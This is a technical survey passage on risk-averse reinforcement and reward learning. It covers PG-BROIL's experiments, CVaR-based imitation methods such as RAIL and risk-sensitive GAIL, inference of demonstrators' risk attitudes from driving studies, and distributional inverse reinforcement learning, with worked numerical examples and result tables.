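Suppose the shortcut saves d in travel costs for each grey step. At α = 0.95, the worst 5 per cent of cases is exactly the −500 case. Compared with going round, each grey step is then worth d + 5 on average and d − 500 in the tail, so its BROIL score is

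λ(d + 5) + (1 − λ)(d − 500) = d − 500 + 505λ.

Crossing is the better choice when λ exceeds (500 − d)/505, which is 0.79 if d is 100. At α = 0.9, the tail also includes the −40 case, and the threshold for the same d falls to 0.62.

Policies trained at high λ moved the point mass straight across the grey ground. At λ = 0.45 the point mass partly avoided the grey ground, and at low λ it took a longer path that avoided it almost entirely. Expected return fell and CVaR rose as λ decreased, except that the policy trained at λ = 0.2 dominated the one trained at λ = 0, even though the latter was trained on CVaR alone.

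Javed and colleagues suspect that this instability comes from the all-or-nothing rule in step 4, because a small change in the policy can move a reward across the cutoff and abruptly change the blend. Their follow-up gives this explanation little support. When they replaced CVaR with entropic risk, whose weights change smoothly in proportion to p_i × exp(−a·v_i), where a sets the degree of caution, the results were similar, although at λ = 0 and 0.2 the point mass now cut across the edge of the grey ground. Entropic risk has the same formula as the cautious reward in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, but PG-BROIL applies it to a policy's average return rather than to a single answer.

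Methods that apply CVaR to trajectories have a related problem, because they learn only from the worst trajectories. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) calls this "blindness to success". PG-BROIL at λ = 0 learns from every trajectory but ignores every reward function outside the tail. Researchers have kept looking for better ways to optimise CVaR, for example in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026).

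### CartPole and a region of uncertain cost

In CartPole, a cart moves along a track while balancing a pole. Javed and colleagues set the reward to b times the cart's position, with b taking seven evenly spaced values from −1 to 0.2. The average b is −0.4, so positions left of centre, which are negative, give a positive reward on average but a negative one if b is 0.2. Lower values of λ again gave a higher CVaR and a lower expected return.

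This frontier is weaker evidence than it looks. Every candidate return is b times the same total position, so the objective has only two solutions. The cart should go as far left as it can if λ is above 1/3 and stay near the centre if it is below. Any policies in between probably result from incomplete training. The printed weight formula also exaggerates the tail in CartPole. Each value of b has a probability of 1/7, nearly three times the 0.05 that the tail should cover, so the formula moves the switch between the two solutions from λ = 1/3 to about 0.59.

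The third test added a red region of uncertain value to the Reacher arm's task. Time in the region earned a bonus of 2 with probability 0.8, a penalty of 2 with probability 0.1, and nothing otherwise. The arm entered the region in fewer episodes as λ fell.

### Learning from a handful of preferences

In the next experiments, the researchers inferred the reward from three to five preferences between demonstrations and compared PG-BROIL with five other methods. Bayesian REX trains on the posterior's mean reward, and "best-fit reward" trains on the single set of weights that best explains the preferences, much as T-REX does. Behavioural cloning, GAIL and RAIL imitate the demonstrations without using preferences, so they received only the better demonstration from each pair. Santara, Naik and colleagues introduced RAIL, a risk-averse version of GAIL, in *RAIL* (2017).

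| Method | TrashBot: pieces collected | TrashBot: steps on grey | Reacher: steps in unseen region | Reacher: steps at target | Boxing: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 | 1.7 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 | −0.2 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Best-fit reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 | −15.0 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 |
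| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 | 23.9 |

PG-BROIL has the best figure in every column, but the reasons differ from task to task.

### Collecting rubbish with TrashBot

TrashBot is a simulated robot that should pick up rubbish in a white area and stay off the grey border. One of the researchers steered it by hand to make the demonstrations. The three preferences were meant to teach that picking up rubbish is good, that entering the grey border is bad, and that a run with more rubbish collected and less time on grey is better. The reward is a weighted sum of three features: whether the robot is on white, whether it is on grey, and whether it has just picked something up.

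Three preferences leave the weights very uncertain. Being on white correlated with the preferred runs but wasn't why they were preferred, and the mean reward gives a step on white about the same value as a piece of rubbish. With both weights at 1, a robot that idles on white for a 100-step episode earns 100 and one that also collects eight pieces earns 108, so learning to collect adds little to the reward PPO optimizes.

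Many of the sampled reward functions penalise being on white. A robot that idles there scores poorly under them, so PG-BROIL gives them more weight, and the blended reward no longer favours idling. In one run, the weights for white and rubbish had a correlation of −0.46, so the samples that penalised white also tended to value rubbish more.

Part of this gain comes from easier training rather than a better goal. The best policy under the mean reward also collects rubbish, because it can do so without leaving the white area, but Bayesian REX's agent failed to find that policy in its short training run. Javed and colleagues similarly think the best-fit agent got stuck collecting the small reward for staying on white.

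PG-BROIL's lead in rubbish collected looks reliable. It is an average over ten random seeds, and in a separate comparison in the paper's appendix, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces while GAIL collected only 3.3, even with 82 times as many training steps. The result for grey ground is less certain. PG-BROIL spent 0.1 steps on grey in the main results but 2.0 in the appendix, which would be worse than the 1.2 for both Bayesian REX and the best-fit reward.

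### A region that no demonstration entered

The Reacher demonstrations came from an agent saved at different stages of training. The researchers chose six with clearly different returns and ranked them by true reward to get five preferences. In the demonstrations, the red region was never near the target, and the arm never entered it. The researchers then trained and tested the new policies with the target in random places, so the region sometimes blocked the way.

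The two reward features record whether the arm is at the target and whether it is in the region. The target's weight was strongly positive in every sampled reward. The region's weight ranged from −1 to +1 because the demonstrations contained no information about it. The mean reward gave the region a slightly positive weight, and Bayesian REX's agent spent 13.5 of its 200 steps there. With no such information, the region's weight should average close to zero, so the positive mean may be chance variation from having only 20 samples.

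PG-BROIL's agent spent 1.7 steps in the region. It spent 102.0 steps at the target, about the same as Bayesian REX's 94.5, given standard deviations of more than 60. Avoiding the region therefore seems to have reduced its time at the target very little, if at all.

The comparison counts time in the region as a fault, but none of the demonstrations shows that entering it is bad. Under the prior from the earlier Reacher test, entering the region would have been good with probability 0.8. The experiment shows that PG-BROIL avoids what the demonstrations give no information about, but not whether it should. In Breakout, the same tendency gave the best policy the lowest bound.

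### Why caution raised the score in Boxing

In Atari Boxing, the score is the number of hits the agent lands minus the number it takes. Javed and colleagues trained a PPO agent for only 20,000 steps, recorded four of its games, and ranked them by score. Pairing each game with the next one in the ranking gave three preferences. The reward was again a weighted sum of three hand-made features: whether the agent hit its opponent, whether it got hit, and whether it stayed away from its opponent.

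Javed and colleagues report that the mean reward and the best-fit reward both heavily weighted landing hits. Agents trained on these rewards stayed close to the opponent to land hits and took many punches in return. The mean-reward agent scored 1.6 and the best-fit agent scored −15.0. PG-BROIL's agent scored 23.9, and no other method scored above 1.7.

This is probably because the preferences left the penalty for being hit uncertain. When two weak boxers fight at close range, hits landed and hits taken tend to rise together, so a handful of games may not be enough to tell their effects on the reward apart. Some sampled reward functions would then penalise being hit while others reward it, and the average penalty would be close to zero.

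Suppose every sampled reward gives 1 point for each hit landed. Half of them also subtract 1 for each hit taken, and the other half add 0.8, so the mean reward subtracts only 0.1 for each hit taken. A brawler lands 30 hits and takes 30, while a careful boxer lands 20 and takes 5.

| Boxer | Return if hits taken cost 1 | Return if hits taken earn 0.8 | Mean return | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
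| Brawler | 0 | 54 | 27 | 0 |
| Careful boxer | 15 | 24 | 19.5 | 15 |

The brawler scores higher under the mean reward. The careful boxer scores higher on CVaR at α = 0.9, by 15 to 0, because the worst tenth of cases contains only rewards that penalise being hit. With the experiment's λ of 0.3, the BROIL scores are 8.1 for the brawler and 16.4 for the careful boxer, who scores higher at any λ below 2/3.

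Caution raised the true score because the true reward, like the rewards in the tail, penalises being hit. If being hit had been harmless, the same caution would have lowered the score. It also helped that the rewards were consistent about landing punches. An agent that only ran away would score about 0, so PG-BROIL's agent must have landed far more hits than it took.

The hand-made features made the task much easier. The true score is exactly the first feature minus the second, so the correct reward was among the candidates, and the learner had only three weights to find. In its Atari experiments, Bayesian REX had to learn 64 features from the screen. Neither the TrashBot nor the Boxing experiment tests what happens when an important feature is missing, a problem that CVaR cannot correct.

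### Risk from luck and risk from a wrong reward

Like PG-BROIL, RAIL measures risk with CVaR, but it applies CVaR to trajectory costs rather than to reward functions. Santara and colleagues noticed that GAIL's policies can match an expert on average but fail badly more often than the expert does, so they added the CVaR of trajectory cost to GAIL's objective, using GAIL's classifier to define the cost. RAIL therefore reduces aleatoric risk under a single learned cost, while PG-BROIL averages over trajectories first and then looks for the rewards under which that average is worst.

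Santara and colleagues tested RAIL on five simulated control tasks, with 18 to 240 expert trajectories per task. The table shows the average true return over the worst tenth of 50 test trajectories.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

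RAIL beat GAIL on all five tasks and the expert on three, though each figure is an average of only five trajectories.

Javed and colleagues attribute RAIL's poor result on TrashBot to its neglect of epistemic risk. TrashBot is also a weak test of RAIL's strengths. The robot moves deterministically, so there is less randomness to guard against. RAIL's three demonstrations were each the better of a pair, but not necessarily good. In one, the robot circled the rubbish without picking it up.

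PG-BROIL can rate a policy as safe even when its return depends on chance. Suppose a policy produces two equally likely trajectories, and two reward functions are equally probable. The first trajectory earns 10 under one reward and 0 under the other, and the second does the reverse. The average return is 5 under both rewards, so PG-BROIL measures no risk, although half of all combinations of trajectory and reward earn 0. Taking CVaR over all the combinations would capture that risk. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2023) uses a single CVaR of this kind, which covers both chance in the environment and uncertainty about which environment the agent is in. Its method plans with a tree search and does not infer rewards from demonstrations.

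### Twenty rewards and the best λ

The averages for Reacher and Boxing come from only three random seeds. In Boxing, the 22-point gap is large compared with the standard deviations of 13.5 for PG-BROIL and 4.7 for Bayesian REX, but three training runs are too few to estimate reliably how often PG-BROIL would fail.

The paper reports its TrashBot and Boxing results at the best λ for each task, which a user without the true reward could not identify, and λ differed widely between the three tasks. Expressed as altered probabilities, the settings look like this:

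| Task | α | λ | Probability of the tail | Weight on the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot | 0.95 | 0.8 | 5% | 24% |
| Reacher | 0.9 | 0.15 | 10% | 86.5% |
| Boxing | 0.9 | 0.3 | 10% | 73% |

The posterior consisted of only 20 sampled rewards. If they are equally probable, as Markov chain samples normally are, the tail in Boxing contains two of them, and those two get nearly three quarters of the weight. A different draw of 20 could give a noticeably different policy. A larger tail would not have been an easy remedy, because Javed and colleagues found that λ has little effect unless α is above 0.8.

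All the preferences were correct, because the researchers ranked the demonstrations by true reward or chose them to illustrate a point. None of the agents learned from raw pixels, which the paper leaves to future work.

### Related methods since 2021

Later work has developed the parts of PG-BROIL separately, and the Boxing result still appears to rest on the original three runs.

In *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023) account for possible error in the estimated reward distribution. They maximise a mix of mean and VaR under the worst distribution within a set distance of the estimate. For VaR, they show that this is equivalent to using the estimated distribution with a stricter risk level.

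Ruan and colleagues prefer VaR to CVaR because it is easier to estimate from limited data. In a test with two actions, 1,000 samples and heavy-tailed rewards, choosing by VaR found the better action more often than choosing by CVaR. This raises a concern about PG-BROIL's use of 20 samples, although its reward weights have a fixed total size, which rules out such extreme tails. Ruan and colleagues report that their method beat BROIL on expected return and on VaR at three levels. Their method optimises VaR and BROIL does not, so the VaR comparison favours their method. It also needs a finite list of states, so it cannot replace PG-BROIL on a robot.

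*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) uses the technique closest to PG-BROIL's. Its algorithm samples possible environments instead of possible rewards, computes the policy's loss in each, sorts the losses to find the cutoff, and follows the gradient of the CVaR. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to uncertain rewards in a simpler setting, where each decision stands alone, but updates the posterior as new rewards arrive. PG-BROIL fixes its posterior before training starts, so its Reacher agent cannot learn whether the red region is good by entering it.

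Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, plan for the worst reward that fits the feedback, without using probabilities. Their algorithm decides which of two given policies is preferable but does not train a new one, and they prove limits on the number of samples and steps it needs.

The PG-BROIL experiments did not include mistaken preferences, but two later papers address them. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the reward wherever the value estimates in an ensemble disagree or human annotators do. With 10 to 30 per cent noise in the annotations, the method kept safety violations near zero, while violations under the comparison methods rose almost in proportion to the noise. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) also combines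 risk aversion with unreliable feedback.

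## Demonstrators who are themselves averse to risk

BROIL and PG-BROIL make the learner cautious because the inferred reward may be wrong. Demonstrators can also be cautious, as when a driver leaves a long gap because the car ahead might brake, although it seldom does. This is caution about aleatoric risk, and most reward inference methods cannot represent it because they assume that the demonstrator cares only about the expected return. According to Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, the demonstrator's attitude to risk then becomes part of the inferred reward.

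### A sure 40 points

Suppose someone cautiously takes a sure 40 points over a coin toss that pays 0 or 100, which averages 50. A learning algorithm has to infer what points are worth to this person, on a scale where 0 points are worth 0 and 100 points are worth 1. If it models the person as indifferent to risk, the toss is worth 0.5, so 40 points must be worth at least 0.5.

The learner adds rewards together, so it values two sure payments of 40 at 1 or more, which is at least as much as it values one sure payment of 100. It would therefore accept 80 points in place of 100, which is a mistake even though the choice involves no chance. The error is larger when the person is more cautious. If the person would also take a sure 30 over the toss, the learner would accept 60 points in place of 100.

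Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by using two functions. The reward describes the task, and a utility function U, applied to the total return, describes the demonstrator's attitude to risk. The demonstrator maximises the expected value of U(return). If U is a straight line, the demonstrator is indifferent to risk, and if U flattens as the return grows, the demonstrator is cautious. With U equal to the square root, the sure 40 has a utility of 6.3 and the toss averages 5, so the person takes the 40. Two payments of 40 have a utility of √80, or 8.9, which is less than the 10 for a single payment of 100. Lazzati and Metelli prove that U never changes which policies are optimal when the environment is deterministic.

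The choice of 40 shows only that U(40) is at least halfway from U(0) to U(100). It doesn't determine whether the person would also take a sure 20. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this ambiguity can lead to wrong predictions in a new environment, and that demonstrations from several environments reduce it. Their algorithms infer U when the reward is already known. They leave the harder problem of inferring both together to later work.

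### A set of distorted probabilities

Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, represent caution as a distortion of the probabilities. In their model, the demonstrator has a set P of probability distributions over what might happen, called the risk envelope. The demonstrator judges each action by the highest expected cost that any distribution in the set gives it,

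ρ(Z) = max over q in P of E_q[Z],

where Z is the uncertain cost, and picks the action with the lowest ρ. If P contains only the true distribution, the demonstrator is indifferent to risk. If it contains every distribution, the demonstrator plans for the worst outcome. CVaR at level α is a case in between, where P contains the distributions that multiply no outcome's probability by more than 1/(1 − α).

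Risk measures of this form are called coherent, and they are the only ones that meet four conditions. An action that never costs more than another is no riskier. Adding a fixed cost raises the risk by that amount. Doubling all costs doubles the risk. The risk of two uncertain costs together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks.

In the coin-toss example, the outcomes are gains, so the person values the toss at the lowest expected value that any distribution in P gives it. If the person takes a sure 40 points over the toss, at least one distribution in P must give 0 points a probability of at least 0.6. If the same person prefers the toss to a sure 30, no distribution in P gives 0 points a probability above 0.7. The two choices therefore show that the highest probability of 0 points in P is between 0.6 and 0.7, which explains the person's caution without changing the value of the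 points themselves.

A set of distributions can also explain choices that no single distribution can. Majumdar and colleagues cite the Ellsberg paradox, in which people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over an urn with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. If the probability of red in the unknown urn ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst-case chance of winning is 0.4 for either colour, so the known urn, with a chance of 0.5, is the better bet in both cases.

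To infer the envelope, the algorithm starts with every possible distribution and removes some after each demonstration. It assumes that each recorded action was optimal, so no small change to the steering or speed would have lowered ρ. A linear program turns this condition into an upper limit on the action's expected cost, and the algorithm removes every distribution under which the expected cost exceeds that limit. In an artificial problem with three outcomes, the algorithm needed only about 20 demonstrations to recover the envelope closely.

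If the demonstrator acts optimally, the algorithm never removes a distribution that belongs in the envelope. With too little data, the learner therefore overestimates the demonstrator's caution. But a mistake by the demonstrator can cause the algorithm to remove a distribution permanently. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm cannot restore removed distributions if a person's attitude to risk changes partway through.

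### Ten people in a driving game

Majumdar and colleagues asked ten people to follow a simulated car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds, the simulation randomly selected one of five speed settings for the leading car. The car slowed down with a probability of only 0.025, but the participants were not told the probabilities. A timer showed when the next change was due.

The researchers split each two-second period into a "prepare" phase, before the leader changes speed, and a "react" phase, afterward. The react phase involves no chance, so they used a standard method to infer each person's costs from their choices in that phase. They then inferred the risk envelope from the prepare phases. This order avoids the error in the 40-point example because the costs are inferred only from choices without risk.

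The most cautious participant dropped back before each change and closed up afterwards. This participant's envelope assigned a high probability to the leader slowing down. Another participant stayed close throughout, and that participant's envelope assigned a very low probability to the leader slowing down.

With one minute of training data per person, the method predicted the following distance in new play better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten participants, by about 30 per cent in the best case. But the average error over all ten was nearly the same, at 5.9 for the method and 6.0 for the risk-neutral model, because one participant's error rose from 5.6 with the risk-neutral model to 11.6 with the method. That person's envelope covered almost every possible distribution, which Majumdar and colleagues suggest was due to too little data. Without this participant, the method's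 average error was 13 per cent lower than the risk-neutral model's.

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), Singh, Lacotte and colleagues repeated the experiment with a steering wheel, pedals and a more realistic simulator. They also replaced the assumption of perfect choices with the Boltzmann formula, using ρ as the cost, and fitted the envelope and the cost weights together. The new model predicted following distance better for all ten participants, by 2.6 to 22 per cent.

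One driver in this study is a real example of risk attitude being mistaken for reward. The risk-sensitive model gave a weight of 0.64 to the cost of falling behind and 0.07 to the cost of getting too close. The risk-neutral model, fitted to the same driving, gave weights of 0.23 and 0.19, which would suggest that the driver cared much less about keeping up. Nobody knows this driver's true weights, but the risk-sensitive model predicted the driver's following distance 13 per cent better. For another driver, the two models had similar weights but the risk-sensitive one still predicted 22 per cent better, so changing the costs was not enough to reproduce that driver's caution.

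*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) models attitudes to risk with value functions from prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Singh and colleagues object that this approach requires choosing the form of the utility function and risk measure in advance.

### Matching the demonstrator's worst runs

A learner can also copy a demonstrator's caution without inferring the demonstrator's attitude to risk. GAIL does not do this, because it matches only how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. Suppose a run has two steps, each either good (a penalty of 0) or bad (a penalty of 10). One driver has two good steps or two bad ones, with equal probability. Another always has one of each, in random order. For both drivers, each step is bad half the time, so the average total penalty is 10. But the first driver's total is 20 in half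 of all runs, while the second driver's is never more than 10.

In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) prove that if two policies' visit frequencies differ by δ, their CVaRs can differ by δ divided by the tail's share of cases, which is 20δ for the worst 5 per cent. Their method minimises expected cost among policies whose CVaR is at least as good as the demonstrator's.

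The algorithm alternates between two updates, as GAIL does. It plays 100 runs with the current policy and uses the current learned cost to find the worst share of the learner's runs and of the demonstrator's. It then changes the cost to widen the gap between learner and demonstrator, measured by the mean plus a multiple of CVaR, and changes the policy to narrow that gap. Santara and colleagues' method, RAIL, compares the learner's tail with the demonstrator's average, so it does not account for how cautious the demonstrator was.

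Lacotte and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with added noise, using 100 demonstrations for each task. The table gives the average return over the worst 30 per cent of runs, with the paper's costs converted to returns so that higher is better.

| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL | Risk-sensitive GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 294 | 109 | 163 | 208 |
| Pendulum | −401 | −1,495 | −1,527 | −1,419 |
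| Hopper | 5,590 | 4,913 | 5,141 | 5,202 |
| Walker | 6,440 | 5,341 | 6,012 | 6,111 |

The problem is clearest in CartPole, where GAIL's average return over all runs was 296, 11 per cent below the demonstrator's 333, but in the worst 30 per cent of runs it was 63 per cent lower. Risk-sensitive GAIL closed about half of that gap.

The other results are weaker. On Pendulum, every method did far worse than the demonstrator. On Hopper and Walker, the new method's lead over RAIL is well within the margins of error, and on Hopper RAIL scored slightly higher on the combination of mean and CVaR that both methods optimise. The demonstrators for these two tasks had trained without the added noise, so they had no reason to be cautious about it. Lacotte and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage when they average only the ten best of the last 100 policies, but choosing those policies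 requires knowing the true cost.

### Inferring a distribution of rewards

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026), first released in 2025, models the reward as random. The same action in the same state might earn an average reward of 1, with wide variation from one occasion to the next. Bayesian IRL also produces a distribution of rewards, but that distribution describes the learner's uncertainty about a single fixed reward function.

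Most IRL methods look for a reward under which the demonstrator's average return is at least as high as the learner's. Wu and colleagues want the demonstrator to do at least as well across the whole distribution of returns, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. Suppose three demonstrator runs return 2, 4 and 6, and three learner runs return 1, 5 and 6. Both sets average 4, so their averages don't differ. But when each set is sorted, the learner's middle return is 1 higher than the demonstrator's, which gives a dominance violation of 1/3.

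The algorithm learns from recordings alone and repeats four steps:

1. It draws random rewards from the current reward network to get sample returns for the demonstrator and the learner.
2. It trains a second network to predict the distribution of the learner's returns.
3. It improves the policy according to a risk measure that the user has chosen, usually CVaR, while keeping the policy fairly random.
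4. It changes the reward distribution to reduce dominance violations, with a penalty for moving far from a prior.

Wu and colleagues prove that the reward updates approach a point where small changes bring no improvement. Halving the target error takes about four times as many steps. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the inferred distribution is the true one, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that behaviour alone can identify it.

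In a 5-by-5 grid, one goal gave a reliable reward and another gave a reward with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A cautious agent went to the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The method found both goals and the higher variance at the second. Bayesian IRL estimated the average rewards reasonably well but missed the variance. The result depends on step 3, because the learner assumed that the demonstrator was cautious. If the learner had assumed that the demonstrator was indifferent to risk, a lower average reward at the second goal would have explained the same choices.

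The next test used simulated robots with random penalties. HalfCheetah, for example, had a 10 per cent chance of losing 70 points at each step above a speed limit. Each method learned from ten demonstrations by a risk-averse agent. ValueDICE is an earlier imitation method that assumes indifference to risk.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |
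| Distributional IRL | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Behavioural cloning | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |

In a separate HalfCheetah experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the dominance loss with a comparison of averages. Performance fell to 0.22 on a scale where 0 is the worst variant and 1 is the full method. They also report that the choice of risk measure matters little unless it is far from the demonstrator's attitude to risk. Users therefore need a rough idea of that attitude beforehand. Wu and colleagues list learning it from demonstrations as future work.

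They also applied the method to 159 recorded sequences of mouse behaviour and compared the inferred rewards with dopamine levels in the animals' brains. The correlation between the averages was about 0.3, which is modest but higher than for the other methods tested.

### Copying the whole distribution of returns

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, object that matching the mean and one CVaR copies only a small part of a demonstrator's attitude to risk. They match the whole distribution of returns, using the Wasserstein distance. If the demonstrator and the imitator have the same number of runs, this distance is found by sorting each list of returns and averaging the gaps between returns of the same rank. For the lists 2, 4, 6 and 1, 5, 6, it is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. If the distance is at most ε, the means differ by at most ε, and the CVaRs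 over the worst 5 per cent differ by at most 20ε.

A policy that depends only on the current state cannot always achieve this. People are often more willing to gamble when they already have €1,000 than when they have nothing, so they may act differently in the same state depending on the reward so far. Lazzati and Metelli therefore let the policy also use the total reward so far, rounded to a multiple of θ to keep the number of cases manageable. They prove that the rounding adds an error of at most Hθ, where H is the number of steps.

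They propose two algorithms, both of which need to know the reward:

- RS-BC is behavioural cloning with the rounded total added to the state. It counts how often the demonstrator took each action in each state at each total, and copies those proportions. The number of demonstrations it needs grows with the number of states and actions, and in proportion to 1/ε³.
- RS-KT also needs the environment's transition probabilities. It estimates the demonstrator's return distribution and uses a linear program to find the policy whose distribution is closest. The number of demonstrations it needs grows as H²/ε², regardless of the number of states and actions.

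The first simulations used 50 random tasks with two states, two actions and five steps. The table gives the average distance from the demonstrator's return distribution, so lower is better. MIMIC-MD is an existing imitation method that also uses the transition probabilities.

| Method | 20 demonstrations | 300 demonstrations | 10,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
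| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0.068 |

The two older methods stop improving because their policies do not depend on the reward accumulated so far. When the demonstrator's policy did not depend on it either, ordinary behavior cloning did best. Coarse rounding hurt RS-KT most. With θ at 0.5 instead of 0.05, its distance after 10,000 demonstrations was 0.106.

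In tasks with 300 states, RS-BC's distance from the demonstrator's distribution was still about 0.17 after 10,000 demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli did not run RS-KT in full on these tasks because its linear program was too slow. After 1,000 demonstrations, RS-KT's estimate of the demonstrator's distribution was within 0.024 of the true one, so the final policy's distance would be at most about twice that, apart from rounding error.

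If the reward is unknown, the learned policy has to match the demonstrator's return distribution under every possible reward. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a manageable number of demonstrations is enough when the transition probabilities are known, but they have no practical algorithm for finding the policy. Like matching feature counts, matching returns copies a novice's poor play.

### Caution, mistakes and false beliefs

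A learner can distinguish caution from low skill by observing behaviour if it knows the reward and the choices are varied enough. Suppose points are the reward, and someone takes a sure 40 points in nine of ten choices over a coin toss that is worth more on average. A risk-neutral Boltzmann model favours the toss, so it fits these choices best at β = 0, which means the person chooses at random. A model that allows for caution can give the sure 40 a probability of 0.9, which makes the ten choices about 40 times as probable as they are under random choice. If the person had taken the 40 only five times, random choice would have explained the data just as well.

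Choices with certain outcomes separate skill from risk aversion more clearly. A cautious person offered a sure 40 or a sure 100 takes the 100, while someone choosing at random takes it half the time.

*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether a learner can identify a risk attitude despite frequent mistakes. A simulated agent followed its risk attitude in only 60 per cent of its choices, and the algorithm still made a preliminary identification after about 100 rounds. This is plausible because, if two candidate attitudes predict different choices in every round, 60 correct predictions out of 100 favour the right candidate by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. But the agent's mistakes were random, and in another test, where the candidates did not include the true attitude, the algorithm became certain of a similar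 but wrong one.

False beliefs are harder to separate from caution. Someone who thinks the coin pays 100 only 30 per cent of the time will also take the sure 40. In the study by Singh and colleagues, the driver who kept the longest gap, about six car lengths, had an envelope in which the probability of braking ranged from 0.5 to 0.85, while the true probability was 0.3. Nobody had told the participants the probabilities, so this driver may have been cautious or may have overestimated how often the leader braked.

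Reversing the bet would help to distinguish caution from a belief that the coin favours tails. If the bet paid 100 on heads before and pays 100 on tails now, a cautious person will still refuse it, but someone who believes that tails comes up 70 per cent of the time will accept. Such a reversal is seldom possible in ordinary driving, because braking by the car in front is always the bad outcome.

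Slow reactions can look like caution as well. Singh and colleagues used the same 0.8-second reaction phase for all ten drivers. A driver who needed longer to react would have had good reason to keep a larger gap, and the model would have attributed the gap to the risk envelope.

### When to copy the demonstrator's caution

A robot car that predicts a human driver's actions should model the driver's caution whatever its cause, but a learner that acts on someone's behalf has to consider why the person was cautious. If the person would bear the losses and understood the odds, the caution is part of what they want, and the learner should apply the same attitude to risk to its own abilities. For example, a car that can brake faster than its owner can keep a shorter gap without accepting a higher risk of collision. Methods that infer the reward and the risk attitude separately make this possible,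 while risk-sensitive GAIL and return distribution matching copy the results of the demonstrator's caution.

The learner should set its own level of caution if the demonstrator's caution came from false beliefs, or if the demonstrator took risks that others would have to bear. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too, because the learner cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a person would endorse their own caution. Lacotte and colleagues suggest letting users ask for a more or less cautious version of the demonstrator, but leave this to future work.

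The number of decisions also matters. A person who faces the coin toss once may reasonably take the 40. A learner that faces it 1,000 times can expect 50,000 points from tossing, with a standard deviation of about 1,600, or a certain 40,000 from the safe option. If only the total counts, copying the person's choice each time gives up an average of 10,000 points to avoid very little risk. Lazzati and Metelli's utility function applies to the total return, so a learner with the square-root utility would toss the coin. This reasoning doesn't hold if a single bad outcome, such as a crash, ends the task.
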